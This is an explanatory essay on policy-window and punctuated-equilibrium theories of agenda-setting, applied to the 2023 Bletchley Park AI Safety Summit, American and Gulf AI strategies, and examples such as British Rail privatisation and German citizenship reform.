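# Policy window theories and international AI governance

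## What a policy window is and what happened at Bletchley Park

A policy window is a short period in which advocates can get decision-makers to take up a problem and a proposal together. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments act on a problem after ignoring it for years. They developed it by studying national governments, mainly that of the United States. Applying it to international AI governance (the agreements, rules and bodies through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together) is newer, and harder because no single government is in charge.

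A natural test case is the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre near London. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of AI, in which they acknowledged that the most capable models might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

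The warnings behind that phrase were old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which cited older books including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak closed the summit by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, on AI as "likely to be the best or worst thing to happen to humanity" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Yet by Sunak's account the declaration was the first international statement on the nature of these risks. Governments could have read the arguments years earlier, so the arguments alone cannot explain why the declaration came in 2023.

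Most people would attribute the Bletchley Park summit to ChatGPT. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, published in TIME, Perrigo (2023) similarly wrote that the chatbot's popularity revived a niche school of thought about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and led policymakers to consider whether to regulate. This may well explain the attention, but it doesn't explain why the attention led to a summit and a declaration rather than a treaty or nothing at all.

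### Why attention is scarce

In this literature, an agenda is the short list of subjects that decision-makers are giving serious attention at a given time. Agenda-setting is the process, often a contest, that determines what gets onto the list. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, start from the observation that problems and possible solutions are both almost unlimited, but very few problems reach the top of the agenda and policymakers consider only a few solutions.

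The standard explanation is the social scientist Herbert Simon's concept of bounded rationality. Decision-makers have limited time, information, knowledge and attention, so they cannot work through every issue on its merits. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) apply this idea to institutions in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. A government can handle thousands of issues at once as long as each stays with its own circle of specialists, who bargain over small adjustments out of public view. Major changes tend to come when an issue reaches the top of the system, which in the United States means Congress and the president, who can handle only one issue at a time, or a few at most. A meeting of heads of government has even less capacity.

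Importance does not decide which issues get policymakers' attention. Cairney and Zahariadis separate uncertainty, which is a lack of information, from ambiguity, which means that there are several reasonable ways to understand the same issue. Research can reduce uncertainty, but it does much less to reduce ambiguity. Their example is tobacco, which people have seen over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but lawful private choice, and as part of a public health epidemic. Each view points to a different policy. AI in 2023 was at least as ambiguous, since people could see the same systems as an economic opportunity, a propaganda tool, a threat to jobs or a danger to humanity.

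How AI is described affects whether people in power listen. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, Signé (2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress. The study found that public attention to AI led congressional attention only when the public was discussing the economic side of the technology. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, even though members of Congress were increasingly discussing ethics themselves.

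Attention also moves on quickly, often before officials have had time to work out a response, so advocates do better if they have a proposal ready before anyone asks for it. The window metaphor refers to this brief opportunity, and its inventor meant it as a warning as much as an encouragement. Cairney and Zahariadis summarise him as saying that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone has used them.

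Participants at Bletchley used "window" to mean a technical deadline. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they saw a "narrow window" for action because developers would release much more powerful models the following year. A policy window is instead a period of political opportunity, which can close while the technology continues to advance.

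### Attention, declaration and binding rule

People who say that governments "acted" on AI in 2023 may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

- *Attention.* Leaders give the subject their time, in speeches, meetings and announcements. This is agenda access. It costs little, and leaders can withdraw it without explanation.
- *Declaration.* Governments agree on a text about what they believe and intend. They have to negotiate the words, and a government that later ignores them may look bad, but it breaks no law.
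- *Binding rule.* A statute, treaty or order puts a legal duty on somebody. Whether anyone enforces the duty is a further matter, which Signé assigns to the separate study of implementation.

American crime policy in the late 1960s moved from public attention to major change without needing a declaration. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all increased together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues, who describe this case, warn against expecting such an outcome, because major change requires access to the agenda but opponents often weaken a reform at the point of decision.

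Later theorists have built the gap into their models. Signé describes how Herweg and colleagues (2015) split the window in two. In an "agenda window", advocates connect a problem with a proposal. In a "decision window", they must get the proposal past parties, vetoes and vote counts. Øvald (2024) revised this model, arguing that an agenda window yields only a policy commitment and that the finished proposal comes later. Most summits generally produce this kind of commitment.

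In the week of the Bletchley meeting, the US government imposed a binding rule on AI by itself, without needing an international declaration first. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that, as Perrigo reported, required companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before release.

The distinction matters for judging the theories because an account of agenda-setting can be right about why leaders turned to AI in 2023 without explaining whether they would ever accept binding rules. The lack of a treaty does not refute such an account, and a declaration does not show that it can explain binding cooperation.

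### The theories in brief

Three bodies of work use the idea of a policy window or something close to it. In the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in 1984, an issue reaches the agenda when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics come together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe the window as a brief chance to join the three, which they call coupling. They say a leading part in coupling is played by policy entrepreneurs, who are people or organisations that spend time, reputation or money to get a proposal adopted.

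Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory in the early 1990s to explain why policy stays stable for long periods and occasionally changes a great deal. Its central claim is that the same institutions, with the same limits on attention, produce both the stability and the changes.

Focusing events are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such events can open a policy window, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, but their effects vary by policy field and over time.

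Other scholars explain the same events by interests and power rather than policy windows, as commentators also did at the time. These explanations give less weight to the date of the summit than to who stood to gain from it. A week before the summit, the London think tank Chatham House, in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), pointed to competition between the United States and China and to Britain's wish to establish itself as a credible leader in AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Perrigo there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

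### From ChatGPT to the summit

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free research preview to collect users' feedback. According to an account quoted in Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The company's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

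The Future of Life Institute's letter is dated 22 March 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also made longer-term demands, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm.

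On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work with the government's new AI model taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding.

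Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted governments and others to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of the three companies that had just been in Downing Street, though no leader of Meta had signed.

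The British government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was in Washington for talks with Biden. The announcement, the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the Downing Street meeting and the experts' warning from the previous week. The stated aim was to "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks". On 4 September the government published five objectives: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of beneficial uses.

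Sunak announced a national AI Safety Institute on 26 October. City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak* reported that in the same speech he argued against any "rush to regulate", saying it is hard to regulate what one does not fully understand.

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park. On 1 November the UK Government (2023) announced the declaration. On 2 November the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by Bengio. The same day, a smaller group of governments agreed with the companies on a plan for testing new models before release. South Korea and France offered to host the next summits.

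### What the declaration contains

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers AI in general, including bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, but its distinctive part concerns frontier AI. The countries use that term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and for some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. They see danger in deliberate misuse and in unintended problems of control, where a system does not do what people intend. They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mention that such systems may amplify the risk of disinformation. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" and "existential", which appeared in the May statements.

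Under the declaration, the countries will work to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country will develop policies based on risk, and they accept that these policies may differ. They resolve to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to continue a global dialogue. They also "look forward to meeting again in 2024", which is the only item with a date.

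The declaration uses cautious verbs and qualifiers. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, including once in the key promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The countries say developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they only "encourage" these developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and no company takes on a duty.

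The declaration omits much of what campaigners had asked for in March. It provides for no pause, licensing, new regulator, inspections or penalties, and it sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop. It does not mention military uses. Sunak said that every nation represented had signed it, but the published text has no ratification clause, only a list of the "countries represented". The government added New Zealand to that list in October 2024.

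The testing plan, which Sunak presented as a landmark, was not part of the declaration. It was an agreement between the companies and what Sunak called "like-minded governments". Perrigo found that the announcement gave little detail. The three leading laboratories had already promised Britain early or priority access to their models in June, and Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added.

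The summit produced no treaty, but nobody had tried for one. Chatham House had written beforehand that the summit would not deliver a regulatory framework, and Perrigo confirmed afterwards that officials had not attempted to agree on enforceable limits. According to the UK Government's summary, several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. There was also a suggestion that developers might in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Participants left these ideas for later summits. Newswav (2023) reported that Sunak also thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but believed that for the moment governments could move faster without laws.

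## The multiple streams account: problems, proposals and politics joined by advocates

In the multiple streams framework, proposals often come before the problems they are used to solve. Advocates work out proposals for their own reasons, hold on to them for years, and attach them to whatever problem leaders are worrying about when the chance comes. This helps explain why governments sometimes turn down a proposal several times and then adopt it. The more common view of policymaking, in which officials notice a problem, compare possible responses and choose the best one, explains this poorly.

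### The garbage can model

The framework grew out of research on how universities make decisions. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen called universities "organized anarchies". Members of these organisations have vague and inconsistent preferences, and often find out what they want only by acting. Members also have a poor grasp of how the organisation works and get by on trial and error ("unclear technology"). They come and go, and the attention they give a decision depends on what else they have to do. DeLeo and colleagues count six assumptions that Kingdon's framework took from this model: these three, plus ambiguity, lack of time and the independence of the streams.

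Cohen and colleagues imagined four streams running through such an organisation: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. A choice opportunity is an occasion when the organisation must make a decision, such as hiring someone or signing a contract. It is the garbage can of the title, into which people throw their problems and solutions. A solution may well come before the problem it is used to solve. Their example was the computer, which they described as "an answer actively looking for a question" as well as a tool that managers discover when they need help with the payroll.

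They simulated the idea with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty rounds. In each round, every participant spends energy on whichever choice open to them is closest to completion, and each problem attaches to the available choice closest to completion. The organisation makes a choice once the energy spent on it, multiplied by 0.6 to represent how readily solutions are flowing, at least equals the energy its attached problems require. Each problem requires 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units of energy, depending on the load. At the heaviest load, the twenty problems together require 66 units, exactly what the participants can supply (5.5 units a round for twenty rounds, times 0.6).

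Under these rules, a problem can leave one choice for another before anyone has solved it. If enough problems leave, the energy already spent on the first choice is enough to make it, and the organisation does so without having solved them. The problems it deals with therefore depend heavily on what else arrives at the same time.

Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams (problems, policy proposals and politics) that policy entrepreneurs join together. He wanted to explain how American agendas form, and never tried to turn the book into a general theory. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, say the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis named the framework and was probably the first to apply it outside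 the United States, in France and Britain. They cite reviews that found 645 articles applying it between 2000 and 2022 in English-language journals alone.

Two of the six assumptions matter most for what follows, and one concerns preferences. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) explain in *Travelling Far and Wide?* that politicians may know they want to stay in power, but early in the process most do not know which policy they want. An advocate who describes a proposal in the right way can therefore change what politicians want as well as what they know. The advocates are not especially rational either. They may have stumbled on their favourite proposal, or promote it to further their careers.

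The other assumption is independence, meaning that developments in one stream do not affect the other two. Taken literally, this is implausible, since experts can see what the government of the day likes. Herweg and colleagues treat it as a conceptual device, in which the streams only need to flow "as if" they were independent. The assumption still matters because, if problems, proposals and politics move separately, their meeting depends partly on timing, which a theory can then try to explain.

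### What makes each stream ready

Governments put up with many bad conditions without treating them as problems. A condition becomes a problem when policymakers believe they should do something about it. They may learn of it from an indicator, such as the unemployment rate or emissions, from a focusing event, or from feedback that an existing programme is not working. Somebody usually has to interpret this information for them. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård called the people who do this problem brokers, and in a democracy they may be journalists, academics, civil servants or lobbyists.

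Comparison with others can also turn a condition into a problem. Kingdon included falling behind a competitor among such comparisons, and Herweg and colleagues give the example of the Cold War, when the socialist states of Eastern Europe competed with the West over welfare spending. A government may therefore come to see a technology as a problem even if it has done no harm at home, because a rival seems to be benefiting more from it.

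In the policy stream, a loose community of civil servants, academics, consultants and interest-group staff works on proposals in a particular field. Kingdon compared their ideas to a primeval soup. Specialists criticise the ideas, combine them and gradually get one another used to them, a process he called softening up. Proposals have a better chance of surviving if they are technically feasible, affordable, in keeping with the specialists' values and likely to win a majority. Governments sometimes organise these communities themselves. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis give the example of European gas policy in *From policy theory to application*. The European Commission did much to create that community, whose members exchanged views at a body called the Madrid Forum.

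This selection happens largely out of public view, and it can rule out a response even to a problem that everyone considers serious. If nobody has worked out how to implement an idea, or if specialists find it unacceptable, it will not be among the options when leaders suddenly want to act.

The politics stream consists of the government and parliament, organised interests and the national mood. Kingdon's "national mood" is what policymakers believe the public thinks, and they can be wrong. Zohlnhöfer studied the German labour market reforms of the early 2000s and found that key politicians had misjudged the national mood. Politicians' perception of the balance of support and opposition among organised interests also matters more than the actual balance. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg add that political parties matter more than the national mood or organised interests in parliamentary systems, and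 that party experts also help to develop proposals.

Even when the mood is favourable, politics is ready only once someone in a position of leadership, such as the responsible minister, takes up the proposal and is willing to look for a majority. Theorists call this person, who uses their office to advance the proposal, a political entrepreneur. A policy entrepreneur promotes the proposal and may hold no office, though one person can play both roles.

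### How windows open and close

A window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream, but not in the policy stream, because a better proposal does not by itself make leaders listen.

For a window to open in the problem stream, an indicator has to worsen, an event has to occur or feedback has to reveal a failure, and leaders have to consider the problem important. In a democracy, the surest sign that they do is a threat to their re-election. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government had promised to bring German unemployment down to a specific number, but turned to the problem only half a year before the next election. Zohlnhöfer argued from participants' statements that the chancellor by then thought inaction endangered the government's survival. Unemployment had been high all along, so on this reading the window opened because unemployment had come to threaten the government's hold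 on office.

A window opens in the politics stream when a new government or minister takes office, or when the perceived national mood shifts. In Kingdon's account, interest groups seldom open windows, because they mostly work to block or amend proposals already under discussion.

The stream in which the window opens affects what the policy entrepreneur has to do. After a crisis, leaders already have a problem and need a response, so the entrepreneur must persuade them that the proposal would help. After a change of government, the new leaders have a programme, and the entrepreneur must show that the proposal fits it and find a problem that the proposal can be said to solve. Sometimes a leader takes the initiative instead and picks a proposal, and with it the entrepreneur who will promote it, which theorists call commissioning.

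Entrepreneurs do better if they have access to decision-makers, persist and negotiate well. They can also raise the stakes for themselves. For example, Ken Livingstone, as Mayor of London, tied his re-election to introducing the congestion charge, a fee for driving in the city centre.

The privatisation of British Rail in 1993 is probably the best kind of evidence for this account. Zahariadis examined six earlier windows, between 1974 and 1992, four of which opened in the politics stream and two in the problem stream. By comparing the couplings that failed with the one that succeeded, he found that the entrepreneurs' position and strategy made a large difference. Anyone who explains privatisation by its merits or by the state of the railway must also explain why these mattered in 1993 and not earlier. The comparison also keeps the country and the proposal roughly constant, which a study of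 a single success cannot do.

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close. Participants may feel that they have dealt with the problem by making some decision about it. They may try to get action, fail, and be unwilling to invest more. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or a minister who cared about the problem may leave office. Or nobody may have a workable proposal. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, quotes Kingdon as saying that advocates who miss the chance "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". The first reason complicates the view that a declaration is a step towards binding rules. If signing a declaration persuades leaders that they have responded, it may close the window that advocates needed to pursue those rules.

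### Conditions that could fail

For a long time the framework consisted of metaphors, and researchers could apply it to almost any story. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer tried to change this by stating its core as the hypothesis that a subject is more likely to rise on the agenda if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. In *From policy theory to application*, they also describe what a researcher has to find before treating each condition as met. The last column of the table below gives an example of how each condition could fail.

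| Condition | What a researcher has to find | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The problem stream is ready | An indicator, event or feedback, and a broker who persuades policymakers that it reveals a problem | Officials know of the condition but do not think it is theirs to solve |
| The policy stream is ready | At least one proposal that is feasible, affordable, acceptable and likely to find support | Experts agree on principles but cannot say how to apply them |
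| The politics stream is ready | A leading politician who actively supports the proposal and will seek a majority | Ministers express sympathy but none takes the proposal on |
| A window opens | A problem that leaders see as a threat to their position, or a change in office or mood | Matters get worse, but leaders see no risk in waiting |
| A policy entrepreneur acts | A person or body that spends time, money or reputation on the proposal | Advocates lack access or give up |

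The hypothesis concerns likelihood, so it could still hold even if one subject reached the agenda without an entrepreneur. To test it, a researcher has to compare open windows in which all the conditions were met with open windows in which one was missing. If subjects rose on the agenda about as often in both groups, the hypothesis would be wrong. Researchers seldom make this comparison, because most study changes that happened. Besides the British Rail study, Herweg and colleagues cite research on the Nixon administration's idea of a national sales tax to fund American schools, which stayed off the agenda because of the state of the politics stream.

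Coupling is the hardest part to observe, and Herweg and colleagues concede that most studies treat it as a black box. They cite one on daily exercise in the schools of Alberta, Canada, which describes the streams in detail but explains the coupling in little more than a sentence, saying that a physician who believed in exercise became the minister responsible. A researcher may find three ready streams and an active entrepreneur and still have to assume that the entrepreneur joined the streams.

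The requirement of a ready proposal has also been challenged. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that decision-makers facing uncertainty can fall back on a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle, which calls for acting to prevent serious harm before the evidence is complete. Which rule they use may depend on their own values, their country's culture and the situation. If Hemesath is right, a government might act during a window without a worked-out solution. A defender of the framework could reply that a precautionary measure is itself a proposal. But if any measure leaders take counts as a ready proposal, every government that acts meets the requirement, so it no longer helps explain when governments act.

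### American AI strategy from 2016 to 2020

The fullest application of the framework to a national AI agenda is by the political scientist Daniel Schiff. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 documents, published from 2016 to 2020, that the US government had posted on AI.gov as key strategic documents. They ran to about 2,300 pages, and most came from the executive branch. Schiff excluded three others from the same period, for reasons such as duplication or barely discussing AI.

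Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs from the documents, recording each mention of a problem, solution, focusing event, indicator or way of framing AI. Each document received equal weight so that long ones would not dominate the results. Schiff wanted to find out whether the emerging agenda was "traditional" (centred on growth, security and expertise) or "transformative" (centred on social and ethical aims and public participation). A "hybrid" category covered subjects such as privacy, safety and trust, which the documents often presented as valuable because they would help people to accept AI.

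Traditional concerns dominated the problem stream, accounting for nearly 96% of the 274 mentions of focusing events and 84% of the 294 mentions of indicators. Schiff used "focusing event" loosely, to include technical advances and AI victories in games, so many of these events were neither sudden nor harmful. The press had reported on harmful events such as biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars, but very few of these appear in the documents. Warnings by well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear either. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, came up as a problem fewer than 63 times, or less than once per document, and Schiff left it out of the main analysis.

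The most common "problem" was the need to realise the benefits of AI. This fits the garbage can model well, because the government already had a solution, like the computer in the 1972 paper, and described the failure to use it as the problem. The counts are also compatible with a simpler reading, that officials wanted economic growth and said so.

Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed AI in ethical terms at some point and 59 discussed innovation. But innovation was the leading theme in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Ethical aims tended to appear in introductions and mission statements, and were less prominent in the sections on what agencies should do.

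The policy stream may explain this. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of the 5,155 mentions: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and wider adoption, access to data, and training a skilled workforce. Fairness and bias appeared as a problem in 41 documents, yet proposals to reform the social safety net or redistribute income through taxes were so rare that Schiff dropped them from the analysis. Schiff suggests that they failed two of Kingdon's tests for survival, because some went beyond what American policymakers would accept and others lacked a technical method. In a 2019 document from the Department of Commerce and its standards institute, for example, contributors broadly agreed that AI standards must take account of ethical considerations, but it was unclear how to do this or whether the science was advanced enough.

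Schiff adds a third explanation, which is that broad aims shrink when they reach agencies with narrow responsibilities. A road safety agency, for example, is equipped to handle the safety of automated cars but not social inequality.

The documents contain the least information about politics. Only 13 mention public opinion as a factor of interest, and 24 propose engaging the public. They often specify in detail which experts should take part and when, but mostly describe the public as people the government should educate or reassure. This may mean that the national mood had little influence, or that civil servants do not write about it in strategy papers.

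The gap Schiff found between ethical language and concrete measures is good evidence that proposals pass through a filter, and that a problem can be widely acknowledged without having a solution attached. It is much weaker evidence about windows and coupling, because Schiff did not examine congressional hearings, lobbying or private meetings, where entrepreneurs would have done much of their work. Strategy papers also leave out ideas that officials rejected before anyone wrote them down. Schiff therefore allows that unskilled entrepreneurs, failed coupling or the balance of political interests could explain the same pattern. One person did all the coding, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have classified the passages the same way.

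The study is still a useful baseline for 2023. Until the end of 2020, the dangers that governments later met to discuss at Bletchley Park were marginal in the strategy papers of the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

### When one plan supplies all three streams

In the Gulf monarchies, by contrast, national plans come from the top. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, examined national AI strategies that the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and Kuwait published between 2018 and 2024. They coded the challenges that AI was supposed to meet as the problem stream, the proposed laws and guidelines as the policy stream, and references to leadership and resources as the politics stream. Two of them coded the material independently and reached substantial agreement.

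In their account, directives such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 and the UAE Centennial 2071 drive the streams, whereas in a Western democracy open competition between groups would drive them. The main problem is dependence on oil and gas, and AI is part of the answer. They find the three streams best aligned in the UAE, which has a detailed strategy, a government AI office and a specialised university. Saudi Arabia comes next. In Oman and Kuwait the problem and the proposals fit together, but the political will to carry out the strategy is lacking.

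It is doubtful that the three streams are independent. If a ruler's plan defines the problem, selects the solution and signals political support, then an analyst who finds all three streams ready has counted one plan three times. Albous and colleagues cannot settle the question with their method, because they took their evidence for all three streams largely from the same strategies. In Bahrain's case, they infer weak politics from the absence of a comprehensive strategy, which is the outcome that weak politics is supposed to explain.

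Herweg and colleagues adapted the multiple streams framework to autocracies in sixteen hypotheses. They expect a proposal to have little chance without the leader's approval, but one that matters greatly to the leader may reach the agenda even if it is unaffordable or technically unworkable. They also expect problems that threaten the regime to open policy windows, though officials have reason to hide problems that the regime's own policies have caused.

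They still think the framework applies. An autocrat has too little time to form a view on everything and has to delegate, so ministries compete for attention and advocates can influence what the leader wants. Organised interests can matter too. In China, the real estate industry and local governments twice blocked a reform of the rules on urban demolition, according to research that Herweg and colleagues cite. This suggests that even in a centralised system, politics can change independently of the proposals that experts prepare.

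The same kind of evidence could show whether the streams in the Gulf states are independent. A researcher might look for AI proposals that officials developed before the national plan, or for problems that ministries reported and leaders ignored until something changed. Without such evidence, the leader's preference explains the strategies just as well and more simply. The same question can arise in a democracy if a prime minister's office defines the problem, drafts the proposal and provides the political backing.

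## The punctuated equilibrium account: long stability and sudden change

Researchers who use the multiple streams framework usually follow one proposal until leaders adopt or reject it. Baumgartner and Jones looked at longer periods. They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology, where Eldredge and Gould had argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods between episodes of rapid evolution.

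Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic's *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* uses German citizenship as an example. A 1913 law tied citizenship to descent. It outlasted the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the post-war Bonn Republic, with only small adjustments in years such as 1977 and 1990. In May 1999 the Bundestag, the German parliament, replaced it with an act that allowed children born and raised in Germany to become citizens whatever their parents' descent. The act also cut the residence requirement for naturalisation to eight years.

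### Why policy usually stays the same

Leaders have limited attention, so they leave most issues to small groups of elected politicians, officials and interest groups. Baumgartner and Jones call such a group a policy monopoly if it controls which proposals in its field reach the legislature. Its members benefit from the current arrangement, so they prefer small changes.

A policy monopoly also needs a policy image that justifies it. A policy image is a shared understanding of an issue that combines facts with a favourable or unfavourable tone. While the image is favourable and few people dispute it, outsiders see little reason to interfere. The American strategy papers that Schiff coded, for example, present AI mainly as a source of growth and security that experts should develop, which suits the agencies and companies already working on it.

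Formal rules make change harder still, because a reform usually has to pass several bodies, any of which can stop it. Together, the rules, the monopoly and the image produce negative feedback, in which a disturbance sets off reactions that reduce it. For example, a campaigner complains about a regulation, the specialists offer a technical answer or a small concession, the press loses interest, and the minister never has to take a position. The resulting stability reflects agreement among those who hold power and do not want to lose it, as Joly and Richter (2022) point out in *The calm before the storm*, so it does not mean that the public is satisfied.

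### How image and venue change together

With positive feedback, one change makes further change more likely. It usually involves both the policy image and the venue, a body with authority over the issue, such as a ministry, a court or a summit.

The process might begin when an accident, a worsening indicator or a change in the tone of press coverage makes people see the issue differently. Politicians outside the monopoly then have a reason to claim authority over the issue. They have different priorities and allies, so they call different witnesses and ask different questions, which spreads the new image further and gives more bodies a reason to get involved. Advocates who have lost in one venue often try to speed this up by venue shifting, taking the issue to another body in the hope of a different decision. According to Beyer and colleagues, a sign of positive feedback is that several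 decision-making bodies take up an issue in quick succession.

In the German case, press coverage moved from the place of "guest workers" in society to a civic identity shared by everyone born in the country. Responsibility for migration had also moved between institutions several times since the war. But these changes do not explain why the reform came in 1999. Gerhard Schröder's government had taken office about six months before the vote, and in Kingdon's framework a change of government can open a window. The two theories are compatible here because the changes in image and venue help explain why such a large reform was possible, while the change of government helps explain its date.

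Joly and Richter describe a similar process between states. Powerful countries defend arrangements that benefit them, and countries that depend on one another are worse off if they depart from common rules alone. Diplomats and campaigners who want change therefore try to build a coalition around a different policy image. The coalition reaches a decisive point when it includes enough states, or a "critical state" whose absence would defeat the purpose. Interdependence then puts states outside the new arrangement at a disadvantage, so the same ties that prevented change now accelerate it. On AI, the United States and China are the obvious candidates for critical states. Both the image of AI and the venues that dealt with it changed after 2023.

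### Why friction makes changes rarer and larger

Institutional friction means the rules and other obstacles, such as consensus voting, that delay an institution's response to new information. Suppose new evidence justifies tightening a rule by one unit each year. A body that can change the rule without effort makes ten one-unit changes over ten years. Another body needs unanimous agreement, and its members think the effort worthwhile only when the rule is ten units out of date. It does nothing for nine years and then makes one ten-unit change. Both bodies end up with the same rule, but the second had an outdated one for most of the decade.

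Researchers compare this to "stick-slip" motion, in which two surfaces under pressure hold still until the force overcomes the friction and then move suddenly. The comparison assumes that the pressure lasts. If the problem goes away in the eighth year, the second body never acts. Leaders may also overshoot when they finally turn to an issue, because people with limited attention tend to underreact to some information and overreact to other information.

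Friction also tends to increase as an issue moves from the first signs of a problem to a final decision. A newspaper can take up a new subject overnight, whereas a new budget needs votes. Beyer and colleagues report a study by Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) of 15 American data series, including elections, stock market returns, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. All of them showed sudden large changes, which were more frequent and more severe where collective action was harder. A later comparison of the United States, Belgium and Denmark found that greater friction went with larger jumps in each country. By the same logic, attention to AI in leaders' speeches should change fairly smoothly, declarations less smoothly, and binding rules in the rarest and largest steps.

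### How researchers measure jumps

To test the theory, researchers examine the distribution of yearly changes in a budget or in the share of attention an issue receives. If policy responded in proportion to many small, independent influences, these changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts a tall peak of very small changes, few moderate ones, and "fat tails", meaning a greater number of extreme changes than a bell curve would contain.

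Kurtosis measures this by dividing the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean by the square of the variance. Raising deviations to the fourth power makes a few large ones count far more than many moderate ones. The table compares two imaginary agendas over 20 years, each with an average change of zero.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly changes | +2 ten times, −2 ten times | 0 in 18 years, +6.32 once, −6.32 once |
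| Variance | (20 × 4) ÷ 20 = 4 | (2 × 40) ÷ 20 = 4 |
| Average fourth power | (20 × 16) ÷ 20 = 16 | (2 × 1,600) ÷ 20 = 160 |
| Kurtosis | 16 ÷ 4² = 1 | 160 ÷ 4² = 10 |

The two agendas have the same variance, but kurtosis distinguishes agenda A, which moves every year, from agenda B, which hardly ever moves. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Agenda A's kurtosis is well below that, and agenda B's is far above it.

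One extreme year can dominate ordinary kurtosis, so most of the studies use L-kurtosis, which is calculated from the ranked values without raising them to the fourth power. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.123, and agenda B scores 1, the maximum.

### Decisions of international organisations since 1980

*Stability and change in international policy-making* (Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg, 2017) was the first comparative study of punctuated equilibrium in international organisations. It examined the policy output of five general-purpose organisations between 1980 and 2015. All five agendas combined longer periods of stability with shorter periods of dramatic change. Differences in friction helped explain why some organisations had more punctuated agendas than others, and why the pattern changed over time within an organisation.

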